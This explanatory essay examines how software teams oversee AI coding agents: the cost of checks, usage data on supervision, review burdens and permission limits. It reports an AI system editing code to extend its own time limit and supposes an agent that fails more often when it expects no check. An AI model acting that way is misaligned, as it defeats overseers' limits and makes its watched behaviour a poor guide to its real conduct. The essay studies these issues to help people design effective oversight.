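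Suppose the agent has made 2,500 deployments without a fault. This record justifies leaving the $50,000 deployments unchecked, but not the $500,000 ones, because an agent that fails once in 2,000 deployments has a 29% chance of producing the same record. At ten deployments a day, the lead would need about nine years to collect enough evidence, and the vendor would almost certainly update the agent before then. Most of the record may also come from small changes, which are weak evidence of how the agent handles large ones.

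A longer record would not help if the agent behaves differently when it expects a check. Suppose it fails once in 20,000 deployments when it expects a check and once in 2,000 when it doesn't. The lead has always checked, so she sees only the lower rate. If a missed fault costs $500,000, then by the rule a check saves $15 on average. The review costs $40, so she stops checking. Once the agent no longer expects checks, the average loss is $250 per deployment. While she was checking, she spent $40 on each review and lost an average of $10 to faults she missed. Her checks were worth far more than the rule suggested because they were also preventing faults.

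For an agent like this, she has to compare the expected loss with and without checks, so she needs an estimate of how it behaves unchecked. She can get one by randomly auditing finished jobs.

The forms of trust therefore affect different parts of the calculation. The developer's relational trust, built over months of work with the agent, is mostly an estimate of *p*. A liability contract, which supports institutional trust, reduces the part of *L* that the company has to pay. Moral trust is the belief that *p* stays the same when nobody checks, and a team shouldn't assume this without good grounds.

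### How people supervise agents in practice

Usage records show that developers supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

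Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The data also fit other explanations that Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input, and some may have turned off approvals simply because the default settings annoyed them. People who disliked the agent may also have left before they reached 750 sessions.

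Users most often interrupted the agent to provide missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). They also commonly interrupted because they had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have done so. Experienced users' higher interruption rate shows that they are still steering the agent, but it is weaker evidence that they would notice a rare, serious fault.

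In the data from Anthropic's business customers, people were also less involved in harder tasks. They had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The figures come from Claude's classification of the records, which tended to overestimate human involvement. On complex tasks in Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, so part of the supervision depended on whether the agent recognised when it was uncertain.

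*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at one mid-sized software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Over the study period, the share of new pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost none to about 90%.

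| Measure | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share approved by a human without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company therefore did roughly 1.7 times as many reviews with comments as before, but about nine times as many requests got no human review.

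He and colleagues measured reviewers' behaviour, not their opinions, so the results don't show that reviewers had come to trust the AI too much. A reviewer with twice the work may approve a change he distrusts because he has no time to read it. Reviewers also took about 20% longer over requests labelled as AI-authored than over others of similar size by the same author, which doesn't suggest blind trust.

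Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of requests that were merged stayed nearly flat, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but these measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other companies may see different results.

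Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI-assisted writing increases the burden of review, which can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. They also said that AI review improves quality and speed, but those who had adopted it did not report less difficulty keeping up. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents said that AI-authored requests had increased the volume of work and changed how they expected authors to communicate. Communication changed most when a submission lacked context, merely repeated a tool's output, or appeared to have nobody accountable for it. A reviewer has reason to trust a change if its author can explain it, but much less if the author pastes in the agent's explanation.

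People also mean different things by oversight. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) analysed 698 threads from January and February 2026 in two new Reddit communities. Members of r/openclaw run agents on their own machines, while r/moltbook discusses a social network on which agents post and people mostly watch. In r/openclaw, "human control" meant permissions, limits on what an agent may do, and ways to undo its actions. In r/moltbook, it was more about who is really speaking, whether to believe them, and who answers for what an agent posts.

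The study's numbers support this contrast only loosely. A statistical model sorted the threads into only three topics, and one analyst labeled them. The model put 79% of the r/moltbook threads under reliability and the risk of failure, which fits poorly with the claim that they were mainly about trust and identity. The study also recorded what people wrote, not how they supervised their agents. But the ambiguity is real and could easily arise in a software team. If the lead promises to keep the agent "under human control", one developer may expect her to restrict its access, while another expects her to take the blame for its mistakes.

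### Does monitoring damage trust?

Among people, surveillance can damage trust. If the lead installs software that records her developers' screens, she gets more information about her team, but they learn that she doesn't trust them and may trust her less in return. A developer who used to stay late to fix a problem may start doing only what the software counts.

This harm mostly doesn't carry over to an AI agent. The agent may not remember yesterday's audit, and it has no free time that it could stop giving to the team. Its behaviour could still change if it's told in its instructions that somebody is watching, because language models respond to the text they're given, but the lead can test for that. The developers' relational trust in the agent doesn't suffer either. They know the agent better if they can see what it does, and the team can be open about the logs.

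Constant monitoring makes moral trust harder to build. If the team watches everything and the agent can tell, the team never learns how the agent behaves unwatched. A friend who has kept your secret for years has given you evidence that she can be trusted, because she could have told someone. An agent under constant supervision has no comparable opportunity to betray trust. When an agent is dangerous, monitoring it is worth losing that evidence.

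Monitoring supports institutional trust, as long as somebody acts on what it finds. But logs of the agent's work also cover the people who work with it, and may include each developer's requests, how quickly he approved a command, and how often he asked about something he was supposed to know. A lead could use these records to rank people, as she could with an agent's estimates of its colleagues. The developers would have good reason to see this as surveillance, and some might wait ten seconds before each approval without reading any more. Planted faults raise the same problem, since they test the reviewer as well as the agent. The lead can avoid some of the damage by telling the team in advance what she records and plants.

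### What institutions can do instead

Passi and Singh object to the common idea that a "human in the loop" is enough to make a system safe. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, they list four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a person who has a pause button must also be able to tell when to press it.

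People without these conditions risk becoming "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they could do little to prevent. For example, if one of the silently approved changes in He's study causes an outage, the log will show who approved it, but not that that person had twice as many requests to review as a year earlier. Passi and Singh therefore recommend that employers assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it.

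An employer can also make the team's safety depend less on anyone's attention. The most dependable way is to limit the agent's permissions, because a limit works whether or not someone is watching. In the example above, a limit that cuts the possible loss from $500,000 to $50,000 also makes the $40 review unnecessary. The limit has to be one the agent can't change. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

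Separate reviewers help if they check different things. One might check that a change does what the customer asked, while another checks what the change can access. If both review the whole change, each may assume that the other has read it properly.

Logs let people check an action later, when they have more time. A later check is enough for a badly worded help page, which can be corrected, but not for an e-mail that has already gone to every customer. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions in its business customers' data were irreversible. A team could therefore leave most of the agent's work to later audits and require approval only for irreversible actions, so that people would have few enough requests to read them. To make logs useful after a failure, Passi and Singh want employers to require audit rights, including access to the relevant records and independent review.

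AI can also do some of the checking. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an AI fact-checker and compared it with people on 1,918 sentences that a language model had written. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the majority vote of several people was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were correct more often (71.3% versus 60.5%). Leaving only those sentences to people raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the people also saw search results and quotations that the AI had found.

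Jain and colleagues found that people who saw only the AI's evidence benefited when the AI was right and were not misled when it was wrong. People who also saw its verdict, confidence and explanation relied on it too much. As people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of assistance made them worse. A team that shows reviewers only the evidence would therefore have to keep measuring whether this still helps. For code, a similar tool would show which lines affect payments and which tests cover them, without a verdict that the change looks safe.

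Anthropic's automated check goes further by deciding most cases itself. It blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row the system returns to manual approvals. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because it expects them to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its experiment supports this view for routine commands, and Article 14 requires effective oversight, not approval of every step. But Anthropic would benefit commercially if regulators agreed, so an independent replication would be valuable.

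### Does this only move the trust?

A sceptic can say that none of this removes the need for trust. If software reads the commands instead of the lead, she has to trust the software and the company that tested it. With Claude Code, the same company makes both the agent and the check. If she appoints a separate reviewer, she has to trust him to read what he approves. Audited logs depend on the auditor, and somebody would have to check the auditor too.

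The objection is right that trust has moved, but some things are much easier to trust correctly than others. The lead can't observe whether the agent would be honest when nobody is watching, but she can find out in a minute whether it can access the payment system by telling it to try with a harmless test account. She can also test an automated check on 1,000 commands she already knows are dangerous, which she could never do with a tired colleague. And she doesn't need an endless chain of checkers, because by the rule above, another check isn't worthwhile once the remaining risk is small enough.

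The objection is stronger when the checks share a weakness. Two checks that each miss one fault in ten will together miss one in 100 if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if they miss the same faults. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught only six of them (5%), compared with the 13.6% they caught overall. People therefore tended to miss the same commands the software missed. Having a person approve everything the software allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

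A team gains more from a second check that works differently, such as a permission limit behind the automated check, or a reviewer who knows something about the customer that isn't in the code. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. For the software team, this would mean changes to the payment system. A $40 review is worth the money there, but only if it is careful, because a careless approval has almost no value.
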